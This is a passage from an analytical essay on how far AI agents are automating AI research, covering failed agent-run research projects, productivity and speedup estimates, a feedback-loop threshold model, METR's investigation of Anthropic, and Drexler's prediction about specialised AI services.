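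The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the research questions. Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions similar to the original researchers', but rejected them after tests on small datasets that they had built by hand or generated artificially. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with time left and more than half the money unspent.

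The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, which raised many of the criticisms that the researchers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, when they should have designed better experiments. So the AI systems were worse at deciding what to do about faults than at spotting them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

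Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment is still good evidence that mid-2026 agents couldn't reliably carry out a research project by themselves. It is weaker evidence of how much they help a researcher who supplies the judgement and leaves the engineering to them.

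### How much AI speeds up its own development

Most figures from the laboratories measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research becomes. Anthropic rated its own AI research and development on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

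If Claude did that 26% instantly and people worked no faster on the rest, research would speed up by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also collaborated on most of the other work, or smaller, if supervising and correcting Claude takes much of the time saved.

OpenAI makes a similar claim. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of a "research intern", which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes as a system that can complete well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek explains, this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not that they could replace three researchers.

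Counting lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, includes an example in which other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of everyone's time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase must therefore include code that engineers wouldn't have bothered to write before, which is probably worth less.

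Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. From past data, they estimate that algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if

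0.065 × (percentage increase in research effort per point) > 1

This requires at least 15% more research effort for each point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a gain of about 16 points, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return may be even lower, but they also expect the return to be rising.

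A feedback loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% per point, making algorithms 1% more efficient leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. So AI could more than double the long-run effect of each increase in research effort, but progress would still slow if staff and chips stopped growing.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

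The newest evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI development much more than many forecasters expected. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

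If this pace continued, ten years of progress at the old rate would take about 5.3 years (3.6 to 6.7 across the confidence interval). This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff. Anthropic had a growing supply of both.

Employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored no more than five points above Mythos 5, this doubling would meet the threshold of 15% per point. If it scored eight points higher, the return would still be 9% per point.

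These answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they aren't conclusive. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The benchmark trend is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how productive people feel.

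The trend depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redaction makes METR's work harder to check. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions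 to model training on its own, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues found.

### General-purpose models with one main use

Most of these systems are not specialised. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, ran on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both general-purpose models. An automated coder in 2028 would therefore probably be a general-purpose model whose coding ability matured before some of its other abilities. Its arrival would be weak evidence that specialised systems come before general-purpose ones.

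When a company uses Claude to improve the training of the next Claude, the result is another general-purpose model, so nobody has to transfer the improvement from a separate coding program. This makes it easier for progress in programming to spread to other abilities, though better training may still raise some much more than others.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the feedback loop going. Suppose algorithms used to double in efficiency once a year, and each doubling added six points to a model's score for legal advice. If AI speeds this up to three doublings a year but each now adds only one point, because models lack data from real cases, legal advice improves by three points a year, half its earlier rate, even though research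 is three times as fast.

The feedback loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose a training run needs two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it free saves only $5 million more. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts like this, since AI is likely to be much better at some parts of model training than at others. For example, programs can test whether code runs faster, but it takes longer to find out whether a new model design is good.

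They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but note that the first could lead to the second. A system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover how models can keep learning while people use them, which Khoja and Hiscott thought would take a breakthrough. METR found faster progress on benchmarks, but this is compatible with either kind of acceleration because benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

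### Drexler's prediction about motive

Drexler expected companies to have little reason to build a unified agent once AI services could build any new service on request. Laboratories now organise their work in a way that looks quite like what he described. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, people decide what needs doing and agents do limited parts of it. AI is taking over research piece by piece, as Drexler expected, but it is doing so with general-purpose models.

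The companies' stated aims look much less specialised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) begins with how AGI can benefit humanity and says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that this goal has become the company's "North Star", and that its chief scientist imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" whose systems work indefinitely and coherently, as people do. Anthropic discusses a similar goal in *When AI builds itself*, which uses recursive self-improvement to mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

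A research laboratory made of many agents could still be a collection of services by Drexler's definition. But he expected developers to aim for such a collection instead of a unified agent, whereas OpenAI wants systems that can pursue research over long periods with little direction. Such systems would need much of the planning and judgement that he hoped to divide among bounded services.

Drexler's prediction has not been fully tested, because it describes a world where services can already produce any other service, and no laboratory has automated research to that extent. Companies may also talk about AGI partly because it attracts investors, while most of their customers buy help with particular tasks. There will be a clearer test if a company automates its research. Drexler will have been right about motive if the company then uses the automated researchers to write cheap programs for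 each customer and stops paying for broader models, and wrong if it has them work on a more general successor.
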